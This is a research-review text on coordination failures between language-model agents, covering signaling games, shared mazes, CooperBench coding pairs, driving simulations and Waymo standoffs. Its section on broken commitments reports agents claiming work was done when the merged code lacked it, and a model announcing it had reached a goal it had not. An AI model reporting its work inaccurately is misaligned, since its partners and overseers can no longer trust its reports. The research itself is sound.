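- Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order of the options in the prompt, so a square meant blue and a circle meant red.
- Gemini 3 Pro sorted the options alphabetically, so a circle meant blue and a square meant red.
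- DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the lever in the first round. After that, a square meant "the same lever as last time" and a circle meant "the other one".

Grok's programs and Gemini's programs each scored a perfect 100 when paired with programs by the same model. When a Grok program was paired with a Gemini program, the two interpreted every signal in opposite ways. Feedback after each round should make this easy to fix, but Grok's program ignores earlier rounds. If Gemini's program doesn't adjust either, the pair loses 100 points.

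In the version with permuted signals, Alice presses one of two buttons without knowing which symbol Bob will see. The players can't rely on alphabetical order, so Bob has to learn the code from earlier rounds. Gemini's Bob declines to guess in the first round, sees which lever was correct and infers what the symbol means. Grok's Alice spends two rounds pressing the buttons in a fixed order, regardless of which lever is correct, so that her Bob can match buttons to symbols. Both programs have Bob do the learning, but they don't work together because Gemini's Bob would take the first of Grok's test presses for a real message.

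Agents also miscoordinate when they follow different conventions for assigning roles. In Narrow Tunnel, which the researchers modelled on two self-driving cars that stalled in front of each other, two agents must swap ends through a gap wide enough for one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's program that agent goes first. When these programs are paired, either both agents wait or both try to enter at once, depending on where each starts. Text agents rarely had this problem. In self-play, Grok 4.1 Fast never failed and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games, perhaps because they could reconsider after a blocked move.

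Hayler and colleagues judge that code agents rely more on fragile conventions than text agents do, although they caution that the scores are not directly comparable. This may be partly because code that one model writes for both roles works perfectly with itself, and nothing in the program shows that another author might choose the opposite convention.

### Changing the words or naming the partner

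Renaming the signals in Cat & Dog doesn't change the payoffs. To test whether it changes the models' choices, the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light. In a separate test, they translated the whole description into German.

With red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had played well before, removed it less often. Qwen3-14B ended the game for 1 point more often, and more often still in German. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini sent uninformative signals in every version.

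Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable, because if "on" suggests one animal more strongly than "red" does, the chance that Bob understands the signal changes. But no wording makes it sensible to end the game for 1 point, because removing the wall earns 5 with any Bob who reports what he sees.

The researchers also told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. If a model has a stable idea of what the light means, two instances could use it and score 10. GPT-5.2 behaved as if this were the case, removing the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. But it turned the light on for both animals, so the other instance couldn't learn anything from the light. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from over 95%. As Bob, they also guessed more often instead of declining.

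Alice has to choose differently for the cat and the dog, and Bob has to know which choice stands for which animal. So a fixed habit, which helps copies of an agent match in a focal-point game, doesn't help here.

### More reasoning and newer models

More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. In Cat & Dog, GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41, which is no clear trend because each average has a standard error of about 1. In both models' logs, longer reasoning made them more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist. Hayler and colleagues label the scores cross-play, but Grok's medium score is the same as its self-play score, so the models probably played with copies of themselves.

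In three newer models, higher effort made Alice remove the wall more often, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

General ability poorly predicts how a model will treat an unfamiliar partner in Cat & Dog. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable overall than GPT-5.2 but removes the wall far less often, and the very large Qwen3-Max-Thinking plays worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B.

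These percentages measure how cautious the models are, not how well they coordinate. Claude Opus 5 used the light every time at low effort. If it used a consistent code and its partner read that code correctly, the pair would earn 10. If not, it could easily lose 10. The table doesn't separate these cases because it counts turning the light on and leaving it off as the same kind of action. Determining whether GPT-5.6 Sol is reckless or uses a code that others understand would require scores with several partners.

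### Where wording helps

Language models can use the meanings of words, which agents trained by reinforcement learning usually can't, so a shared description sometimes gives language models a convention that works.

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each of two players receives a card numbered 1 or 2 that the other can't see. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees this choice before making their own. If both choose B, they score 8, whatever their cards. They can score 10 if the first player uses A and C to show which card they hold. A for 1 and C for 2 works as well as the reverse, so agents that cannot use labels have to settle for 8. The code agents mostly agreed on A for 1 and C for 2, and averaged 9.53 when paired with programs from other models.

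This works, while the light in Cat & Dog fails, because letters and numbers each have one familiar order. GPT-5.2 wrote an even more careful program. Its first player always chooses B, which avoids the risk of signaling, but its second player reads A as 1 and C as 2 in case the partner uses that code.

Text agents also used meaning well in Hint-Guess. Each card has a number and a letter, and the guesser must find a target card in its own hand. The hinter knows the target and shows one card from its own hand. The obvious hint is an identical or similar card, but sometimes a good hint resembles none of the guesser's cards. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. If the target is 2B, the hinter can show 3C. The guesser can reason that a partner who meant 1A would have shown 1A, so the target must be 2B.

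Hayler and colleagues tested four models in four such situations, with 12 games per model and situation. In three situations, including one where the hint shares nothing with the target, every model gave the hint a person would give, and every game succeeded. In the hardest situation, which combines similarity with this kind of inference, 92% of games succeeded. Across a wider set of hands, the text agents did about as well as people, who find the target 75% of the time.

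A few failures were odd by human standards. In one, the target was 1C, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its own 1C to indicate it. Grok 4.1 Fast also held a 1C and would have won by choosing the matching card. Instead, it sorted the cards in both hands, noted that 1C was second in Claude's list, and chose the second card type in its own list, 2A. Code agents often wrote rules of this sort and did badly in the game. Such a rule can identify the target for many combinations of hands, but only if both partners use it.

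### Where wording hurts

Wording can also keep agents from finding a good solution. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the only code that always scores 10 is A for card 2 and C for card 1. The alphabetical code, A for 1 and C for 2, can average at most 7.5 because it scores 0 when the first player holds a 2 and the second a 1.

GPT-5.2 found the best code. Claude Opus 4.5 instead used A for 1 and B for 2, a convention it called natural, and its program averages 9 in self-play. When paired, programs from different models averaged 6.48, below the safe score of 8. This game has a single best code, yet the programs coordinated better in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, which has two equally good ones. Models can disagree here because the code with the highest payoff differs from the one suggested by alphabetical order.

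Two other games are designed to create this conflict. In the Semantic Selection Game, one lever has the highest reward, 1.01, and a "big red arrow" points to another. Of the five models, only Gemini 3 Pro reliably wrote programs that chose the lever with the highest reward. All six of Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow, and other models switched between the two.

In the Semantic Convention Game, two players must choose between two codes. Alice knows which of four numbered columns is correct and picks a row from A to D, and Bob then picks a column. The code A–1, B–2, C–3, D–4 earns 1 point every time. A code with no alphabetical pattern earns 1.01 points. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, they always score zero.

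A player who expects a fraction *q* of partners to use the higher-paying code should use it too if 1.01*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above about 0.4975. The extra hundredth of a point matters little unless players treat the higher reward as the thing to coordinate on. An agent designed to ignore labels would choose the higher-paying code, while one that looks for focal points might choose the alphabetical code. Both principles are defensible, but if two agents follow different ones and so choose different codes, they earn nothing.

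### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose fixing this by having developers agree on a principle in advance and put it in their agents' prompts. This principle, called a coordination-friendly definition (CFD), does for language models what a shared learning rule does for trained agents. It has to be short and general enough to work with different kinds of agents.

Under the hand-written version, the agent should avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. An action does so if the agent could replace its signal with a different but equivalent one, or if two similar players could swap roles. In Cat & Dog, using the light fails this check because the opposite code would work just as well, while removing the wall passes.

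The table shows scores for text agents in self-play, with failure rates in brackets. In the one-shot Matrix Game, players choose a row and a column of a large grid and earn a point if they meet on one of several good cells.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With CFD | GPT-5.2 | With CFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | −0.75 (53%) | 5.00 (0%) | 4.50 (9%) | 5.00 (0%) |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.80 (4%) | 50.00 (0%) | 82.71 (16%) | 50.00 (0%) |
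| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 82.01 (8%) | 49.64 (4%) | 76.95 (14%) | 49.91 (2%) |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 (23%) | 8.22 (5%) | 8.92 (10%) | 7.64 (18%) |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 (21%) | 7.78 (3%) | 7.88 (20%) | 7.20 (13%) |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 (14%) | −15.86 (30%) | −13.00 (10%) | −13.72 (10%) |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 (34%) | 0.97 (3%) | 0.78 (22%) | 0.84 (16%) |

In Cat & Dog, the definition eliminated the failures. With it, every cross-play pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 also scored 5 in every game. The researchers also tried a prompt with examples of good play from three other games instead of the definition. One of those games, Tiny Hanabi Fixed, has a very similar choice between a code and a safe option. Judging from the averages and standard errors, Bob misread the light in 12 of 80 games with the plain prompt, in six with the examples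 and in none with the definition. The sample is too small to show that the examples helped.

The largest drop in score came in Ad-Hoc Conventions. Both models now revealed the lever in every round and scored exactly 50. Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.80 and failed in 4% of games, so it lost about 46 points per game to prevent two failures in 50 games. Its failure rate still improved, because that measure counts only games that score below the safe 50. Even without a prior convention, players can average 90 if Alice keeps to one code and Bob corrects his reading after a wrong first guess, since they then score either 80 or 100.

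Hayler and colleagues call reliance on arbitrary conventions *over-coordination* and excessive use of the safe option *under-coordination*. They prefer under-coordination because it avoids catastrophic failures. They also note that Off-Belief Learning would have the same problem in this game, because an agent that treats its partner's past signals as random can't learn a code from them.

Brittle Bridge shows that caution can also fail. With the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast avoided collapses but ran into the deadlocks described earlier. Under the definition, agents should avoid arbitrary roles, but one player has to go first and the rules give no reason to prefer either. The agents therefore need a way to make an arbitrary choice together.

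Failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's average score also fell in six of the nine, including the five-lever game. Several of these drops in score are small enough to be due to chance.

Code agents benefited less from the definition. In Cat & Dog, the average score for programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, close to the safe score of 5. In Ad-Hoc Conventions it rose from 25.49 to 36.23 but remained below the safe 50. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed it fell from 9.53 to 7.10. The definition discouraged the alphabetical code that had been working, but not all programs found the safe alternative or handled a partner who used it. The definition helped in the Semantic Selection Game, where the models now agreed on the highest reward, but did not significantly improve results in the Semantic Convention Game.

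All these tests gave the definition to both agents. A developer whose partners haven't adopted it can expect a smaller benefit. In Cat & Dog, an agent that follows the definition scores 5 as Alice. As Bob, if its partner uses the light, it can only decline, which earns 0.5, so the pair averages 2.75 across the two roles. That is still better than the zero that two agents with unrelated codes average.

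### Letting a model write the definition

The researchers also automated the search for a better definition. They had GPT-5.4 propose and revise definitions, and tested them on Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge with programs by Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok wrote each program without seeing the definition. A model prompted separately as a critic then checked each role against the definition and rewrote the program if necessary.

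The search began with five short definitions and ran for 20 steps. At each step, GPT-5.4 changed one of the best definitions so far, for example by adding, removing or rewording a point. The researchers first compared the new version with its parent on one game, using the same starting programs for both versions. If the new version did better, they tested it on both games and kept it unless another definition did at least as well on each and better on one. At the end, they put scores from the two games on a common scale and chose the definition with the best average.

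The winning definition is one sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written one. Under it, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one particular unstated reason. Agents should therefore consider what happens if the partner reads an action differently, rather than whether a convention has an equivalent alternative, as in the hand-written version.

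The definition found by search improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results as a text agent more than the hand-written one did, although the search had used only programs. Scores also rose modestly when programs by different models played together, but not when programs by the same model did. Neither definition raised scores in the researchers' small version of Hanabi. A search over two games can easily miss principles that matter in other games, and Hayler and colleagues suggest that more training games would help.

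### What the failures have in common

In the abstract of an earlier version, Hayler and colleagues blamed the failures on the models' limited understanding of the coordination problem and poor reasoning about the partner. In the full paper, they add that the models may also fail to notice that no convention exists, and they say their experiments can't separate these causes.

In Cat & Dog, different reasoning can lead to the same action and score. Alice might use the light because she never wonders whether Bob shares her code, or because she does wonder but wrongly concludes that he will probably read it her way. She might also judge Bob correctly and use the light anyway because she dislikes losing 5 points for certain. The researchers did find a strong aversion to that loss.

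In its recorded explanation, Gemini 3 Pro noted that either code was possible and still chose one, so it doesn't seem to have overlooked the problem. GPT-5.2 described its own reading as the natural one and expressed no doubt. These explanations may not reveal why the models made their choices. For three open-weight models, the researchers found that the private reasoning closely matched the explanation given with each move, which they take as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But both texts could omit the real reason for a choice.

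Results from other games are evidence against a general inability to reason about partners. In Hint-Guess, text agents worked out what a partner would have shown if the partner had meant another card. In the Trampoline–Tiger game, Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger, and only Alice knows which. She should jump only if it is the trampoline, so Bob can infer from her jump that it is safe to pull. Several models wrote programs that solved this game, while two common reinforcement-learning methods usually produced an Alice who never jumps and a Bob who never pulls. This is weaker evidence than the Hint-Guess result because a model that writes both roles doesn't have to infer what a separate partner is thinking.

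The success of the coordination-friendly definition doesn't identify the cause either. The definition prompts an agent to notice arbitrary conventions, but it also includes an instruction to avoid them, which an agent could follow without understanding anything about its partner.

Changing the price of removing the wall would help. If removal costs *c* points, the safe choice earns 10 − *c*, and using the light is better only if

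*p* > 1 − *c*/20.

A tester could lower the cost of removal step by step and see when Alice stops using the light. If she switches at a cost of 2, she is acting as if she is 90% sure that Bob shares her code. If she still uses the light when removal is free, doubt about Bob isn't affecting her choice. The tester could then ask her how likely Bob is to understand the signal and compare her answer with how often real partners do. If she says 90% when the true figure is 50%, she has misjudged her partner. If she says 50% but still uses the light when removal has a cost of 5, she knows Bob may not understand the signal but doesn't act on that knowledge.

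## Tasks in which agents can talk or play repeatedly

If Alice and Bob could talk before a game of Cat & Dog, they could agree in one sentence on what the light means. Deployed agents can usually exchange messages. In experiments that allow conversation, agents avoid some failures, but most pairs still do much worse than one agent working alone.

### Mazes split between two agents

*The Collaboration Gap* tests 32 language models on 6 × 6 mazes. Two agents each receive a text map of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and together the two maps show the whole maze. The agents alternate writing messages for at most 50 turns, and may describe cells and propose moves in any way they like. They move one cell at a time, only when both agree, and the game ends if they step into a wall.

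Because the messages have no fixed format, another language model, GPT-4.1, reads each transcript and extracts the agreed route. A program checks this route under many possible notations and counts the most favourable result. The score is

(*a* − *b*)/*a*,

where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position. Agents that stop two steps short on an eight-step route score 0.75.

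Each model also solves mazes alone, either with the full map or with both partial maps. The partial maps are the fairer baseline because the lone agent has to combine the same information as a pair. About a third of the models do clearly worse with partial maps than with the full one. Nearly all of them lose more performance when they have to work with a copy of themselves. GPT-4.1-mini can solve these mazes alone, but two copies of it reached the goal in only 1% of games.

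Part of this loss may come from the rules, since a lone agent can review its whole route before submitting it, while a pair can't take back a move once both have agreed. But two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99 under the same rules, and they lost very little by working together even on 10 × 10 mazes. The gap in other models from 2025 may therefore shrink in their successors, at least for small mazes.

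### One pair of numbers, two meanings

In one recorded failure, two copies of the model grok-3 used different conventions to describe cells by pairs of numbers. One put the row first, the other put the column first, and neither mentioned the order it used. Comparing their coordinates for the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) didn't reveal the mismatch, because both are written the same way in either order.

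The cell to the right of the start was open, and the cell below the start was a wall. The first agent could see the open cell and called it (1, 2). The second agent, which used a different notation, could see the wall and also called it (1, 2). The first agent then abandoned its correct reading, reasoning that a wall on either map rules out a move. The agents agreed to move down, into the wall. The first agent had also mistakenly reported the cell below the start as open, although its map hid that cell.

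Talking made things worse here because a message replaced a correct belief with a false one. Talking could also have solved the problem if either agent had written that (1, 2) was the cell to the right of the start, since the other could then have noticed the difference.

### Copies and strangers

The next table shows the average scores for four models from different developers. The model on the left sends the first message, and the diagonal shows each model paired with a copy of itself.

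| First speaker | claude-sonnet-4 | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4.1 | grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Averaging these scores gives about 0.67 for the diagonal and about 0.74 for the other twelve cells. The SP–XP gap is therefore about −0.07, so these models did slightly better with other models than with copies of themselves. Their performance dropped much more when they went from working alone to working with any partner.

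The negative gap is probably an artefact. Two copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes split up and explored the maze separately, which the grading program couldn't handle, so their score of 0.48 is too low. Without that model, the means are 0.74 for copies and 0.75 for different models.

Averaged over both speaking orders, each of the six pairs of different models scored at least as high as the mean of the two models' scores with their own copies. So, unlike in the invented matrix earlier, the low average does not hide any incompatible pairs.

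Results from weaker models provide some evidence that agents score lower with a different model than with a copy of themselves. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored 0.36 with its copy and gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.39 with its copy, but together they averaged only 0.30. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite also did far better with the larger gemini-2.5-flash than with gpt-4.1, which the researchers saw as a possible sign that models from the same family work better together. However, gemini-2.5-flash is a better partner than gpt-4.1 in most of these tests, which could explain much of the difference.

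Copies of the same model disagree less often than different models do. The researchers had two language models look for disagreements in about 2,600 conversations, and they found them in roughly half. Adjusted for the strength and developer of the models, the odds of a disagreement between copies were 0.60 times the odds between different models. If different models disagreed in 50% of their conversations, for example, copies would disagree in 37.5%. When copies did disagree, they were as likely as other pairs to argue about strategy or notation.

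Agents that disagree less do not necessarily work together better. In one conversation, gemini-2.5-flash misread an open cell on its own map as a wall and proposed turning back. Grok-3-mini objected that Gemini had earlier described the cell as open, and Gemini corrected itself. When two copies of grok-3 were paired, the first agent should have raised a similar objection, but it accepted its partner's claim even though the claim contradicted the first agent's own map.

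### The first message

Which model speaks first has a large effect on the score. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 worked with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. In all six pairs of different models in the four-developer table, the score was also higher when the model that did better with its own copy spoke first. The average was 0.79 in that order and 0.68 in the other. Some of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance.

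O3's opening messages suggest why. In one example, o3 stated that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, listed every cell on its map, asked about particular hidden cells and checked where its partner was standing. An opening message from gpt-4.1-mini explained a few symbols and suggested moving right or down. When gpt-4.1-mini opened this way, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time without first combining the maps.

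The researchers tested the effect of the opening message with a method they call relay inference. O3 wrote the first message to a weaker model, and a second copy of the weaker model then replaced o3 for the rest of the game. O3's message substantially improved the score. O3 had seen only its own half of the maze when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the solution. The message gave the two weaker agents a shared notation and a clear description of half the map.

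The longer two copies of a weaker model had talked before o3 replaced one of them, the less o3 could improve the result. A developer with a limited budget for a strong model should therefore use it at the start of the conversation.

A broader analysis of 53 model pairings gave a similar result. Pairings that did more to agree on the start and goal, share their maps and merge them scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Planning several moves ahead helped only if the agents had done some of this work first. Because this analysis compares different models, the correlation may arise because good models do everything better. The relay experiment is stronger evidence because it changed who wrote the opening while the same weak models finished the game.

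### Agreeing too early

Two agents can also agree on an action before they have combined what they know. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when agents tell each other only which action they prefer.

In their simplified task, three hidden numbers *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. In one version, the probability that action 1 is correct, rather than action 0, is

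½ + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

Suppose the numbers are +1, −1 and +1. Alice knows nothing about *b*₂, so her first estimate is 0.70. If she sends Bob this estimate, he can work out that *b*₁ is +1 and lower the estimate to 0.55. From his reply, Alice works out that *b*₂ is −1, so she lowers the estimate to 0.45 and correctly switches to action 0.

If they exchange only their preferred actions, Alice proposes action 1 and Bob agrees. He would also have agreed if *b*₂ had been +1, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and never switches, even after further rounds. In this version of the task, the agents settle on the worse action in a quarter of cases.

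When Shi and colleagues gave the maze task to existing language models, the probabilities the models stated were often no more useful than proposed actions. Results consistently improved when the researchers corrected the probabilities so that, for example, actions given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. With corrected probabilities, agents can tell a confident proposal from a weak preference.

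### Coding agents with a shared project

Mazes are artificial, but programmers face a similar problem when they change the same code at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same version of a library. The features often require changes to the same lines, but the researchers showed that they are compatible by writing a joint solution for every set of features.

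The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. Afterwards, a program merges their changes, and a small language model resolves trivial clashes, such as differences in formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent adds both features alone. All pairs consist of copies of one model, so this is self-play with text agents.

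| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The first column is the number of successes divided by 652. Every model did worse in pairs, and across the five models, pairs that could exchange messages completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. Khatua and colleagues give 30% in their abstract and 41% in an analysis that weights all levels of difficulty equally, so the size of the drop depends on the method.

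Messages made almost no difference to the final success rate, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. Agents used the messages largely to prevent clashes between their edits. This did reduce clashes, but software could also repair them. With a plain merge and no further repair, GPT-5 pairs passed both sets of tests in 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. When the program also repaired clashes automatically, both figures rose to 28%.

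In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items in a list. The first had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which should be off by default, and the second had to add an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. To avoid a clash, the second agent also included the first agent's option in its version, but reported it as on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

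The prompt may have encouraged this focus on line numbers. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and to specify exact files and lines, but none to compare default values or other details of how the code should behave.

*When Agents Coordinate* (2026), another coding study, contains a purer convention mismatch. Eight agents each programmed one step of a calculation, and all ten runs failed over whether to round after each step or only at the end. The agents had to follow the same rule, but none was assigned to choose it. Both rules are reasonable, yet they can give different results. Adding 1.4 three times gives 3 if each number is rounded first, and 4 if only the total is rounded.

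### Promises, false reports and missing answers

The researchers read the records of 50 failed CooperBench runs to find out why pairs fail. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, such as when an agent heard its partner's plan but continued as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. Another 32% involved broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported it as done, but the merged code didn't contain it. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, including direct questions that went unanswered. The order of these causes is uncertain because the sample is small and the categories require judgement.

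Some of these failures happen only because the agents can talk. An agent that has read a false report of completion has no reason to write the missing check itself, as it might have done if it had heard nothing from its partner. In the mazes, copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes kept confirming the previous move without proposing a new one. Cohere's command-a model sometimes announced that the pair had reached the goal when they had not.

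Comparing a pair of agents with a single agent also includes the effect of separate workspaces. A single agent can inspect and run all its code, but the members of a pair can't see each other's changes before the merge, so neither can check whether the other's reports are true. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) sets out a design to separate these factors by varying when the agents work, what they can see of each other's code and how they communicate.

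In a smaller CooperBench test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each added agent brought another feature that had to work. If features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, about 83% each, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates are lower, which suggests that coordination problems caused some of the additional failures.

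### Shared records of who does what

Several newer systems give coding agents a shared record of the work in addition to messages. *AgentRoom* (2026) studies a workspace that merges simultaneous edits automatically. Without coordination, several agents did worse than one agent with the same amount of computation. Automatic merging gave the agents identical files but didn't make their plans compatible. Most of the improvement came from letting agents claim files, announce their progress and check what the others were doing. Language models judged most of the code, so the evidence about its quality is weaker than in CooperBench.

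*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that a shared log cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to zero. Sarkar was testing his own software, but the result makes sense because an agent can easily avoid a task once it knows another agent has taken it.

Better organisation can also bring a pair back to the level of a single agent. *Relic* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than those in the original study, on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent completed 26, two agents with the standard set-up completed 13, and two agents with the Relic system for organising teams completed 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is negligible, but the rise from 13 to 28 shows that the loss in the standard set-up is avoidable. Using a more capable model had not been enough to prevent that loss.

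Messages may help less when agents need a common view of a changing situation. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for simulated physical tasks, success averaged 48.0% when one planner saw all the agents' observations. Agents that planned separately succeeded 36.7% of the time without messages and 39.6% with them, so messages closed only about a quarter of the gap.

None of these coding results shows how agents from different developers would work together. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) sampled simultaneous changes to public projects and found text conflicts in 41.7% of pairs from different coding agents and 19.8% of pairs from the same agent. But the difference was smaller and statistically uncertain within the same projects, so the paper does not claim that mixing developers causes more conflicts.

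### Conventions that form through repeated play

Agents can also develop a convention without discussing it if they play often enough and remember the results. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studies this with a naming game. Two agents from a population each choose a name from a list, and their prompts include a record of choices and payoffs from earlier rounds. Over many meetings, the whole population can settle on one name.

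The name a population settles on depends partly on preferences the models had before the game. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they favoured A from the start, and their populations settled on it. When they had only two names to choose from, the outcome varied by list. The table shows how often the more successful name won in 40 runs.

| Names | Winner | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 |
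| X and Y | X | 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 |

For the first three lists, two populations that had never met would already share a convention. With the fourth list, if the other 16 populations settled on J, two populations drawn at random would have different conventions about 49% of the time. Their members would coordinate well within their own population but fail at their first meeting with a member of the other. The 24 wins for F are also consistent with a coin toss, so chance could have decided between the names, as it does between equal levers in reinforcement learning.

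Whether further play would repair such a mismatch depends on how the agents use their memories. Suppose an agent used to F meets one used to J. If both give most weight to their long history with their original partners, each will keep using its usual name and they will continue to fail. If both copy the partner's last choice, they will keep swapping, like the copying agents in the lever game. They can match if one adapts faster than the other. Feedback alone was not enough in the Ad-Hoc Conventions game either. If the agents can talk, one can propose a name, which works as long as the other accepts it and doesn't propose a different one at the same time.

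## Miscoordination in driving simulations and in systems already in use

Agents from populations that have settled on different names can fail to coordinate when they first meet. The same could happen on a road, because countries differ on which way drivers should move when an ambulance comes up behind them. Hammond and colleagues tested this in a simulation because they found no suitable historical example or existing result to illustrate miscoordination between advanced AI agents.

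### Two countries' traffic rules on one road

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, by training each one further on questions and answers about one country's traffic rules. GPT-4 wrote these examples, and people then reviewed them. One copy learned the US rule of moving right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left.

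In each simulation, the two models controlled cars on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene to both in words. Each model then chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". The run counted as a failure if conflicting actions blocked the ambulance.

The pair with different rules failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). If the runs are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 62–88% and 1–17%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

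The conflicting rules may not explain all of the blocking either. Hammond and colleagues report a cross-play result but no self-play result, which would show how two US-trained models or two India-trained models did together. Fine-tuning can make a model worse in ways unrelated to left and right, so these pairs might also have blocked the ambulance sometimes.

In practice, a developer would set a car to follow the rules of the country it drives in, and one line in each prompt naming the country might have prevented most of these failures. Hammond and colleagues argue more broadly that agents can't always announce a convention before they have to act. They expect communication to solve many coordination problems among advanced agents, but not those that call for split-second decisions. The experiment illustrates this point but doesn't test it, because it didn't compare cars that could exchange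 messages with cars that couldn't.

The researchers call the experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and steer continuously. Its design is closer to Cat & Dog than to real driving.

### Two Waymo cars that waited for each other

In July 2024 Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the study by Hayler and colleagues, posted a video of two driverless Waymo cars meeting on a real street. According to the study, the cars hesitated at a narrow passage while each tried to let the other through. The Narrow Tunnel game is based on this incident.

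Both cars came from one company and presumably ran the same software, so they were probably following the same conventions. Waiting works well when the other driver is a person, who will usually go first. But when both cars wait, nothing changes, so each still has the same reason to wait. Software that always makes the same choice in the same situation can't end this deadlock unless the cars' situations differ, for example because one is closer to the passage.

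In the tests' terms, this is a failure in self-play. The SP–XP gap might not reveal it, because the self-play score is itself low. In a convention mismatch, by contrast, one company's cars might give way to traffic coming uphill and another's to traffic coming downhill. Each company's cars would pass one another easily but have trouble passing the other company's cars.

Some randomness would be enough to end the deadlock. Suppose each car moves forward with probability *p* at each attempt. Exactly one of them moves with probability

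2*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = ½, the cars need two attempts on average, but in a quarter of attempts both move towards each other. With *p* = 0.1, both move in only 1% of attempts, but they need between five and six attempts on average. Designers therefore have to trade delay against the risk of a collision.

A company that controls both cars can do better by sending every car in its fleet a fixed rule, such as letting the car with the lower vehicle number go first. The rule wouldn't help with a car from another company unless both companies had adopted it.

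The video shows how the cars moved but not what their software computed, so Hayler and colleagues' explanation is an outside interpretation. Waymo doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly.

### Later standoffs

Several later incidents look similar, but not all of them are miscoordination. A useful test is whether either car would have got through if a person had been driving the other.

The closest parallel comes from a weak source, an undated post on a British taxi-trade blog. The post, DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, describes a clip of two Waymos that met head-on in a street with room for only one. Both hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past. A human driver would probably have reversed or waved the other car through.

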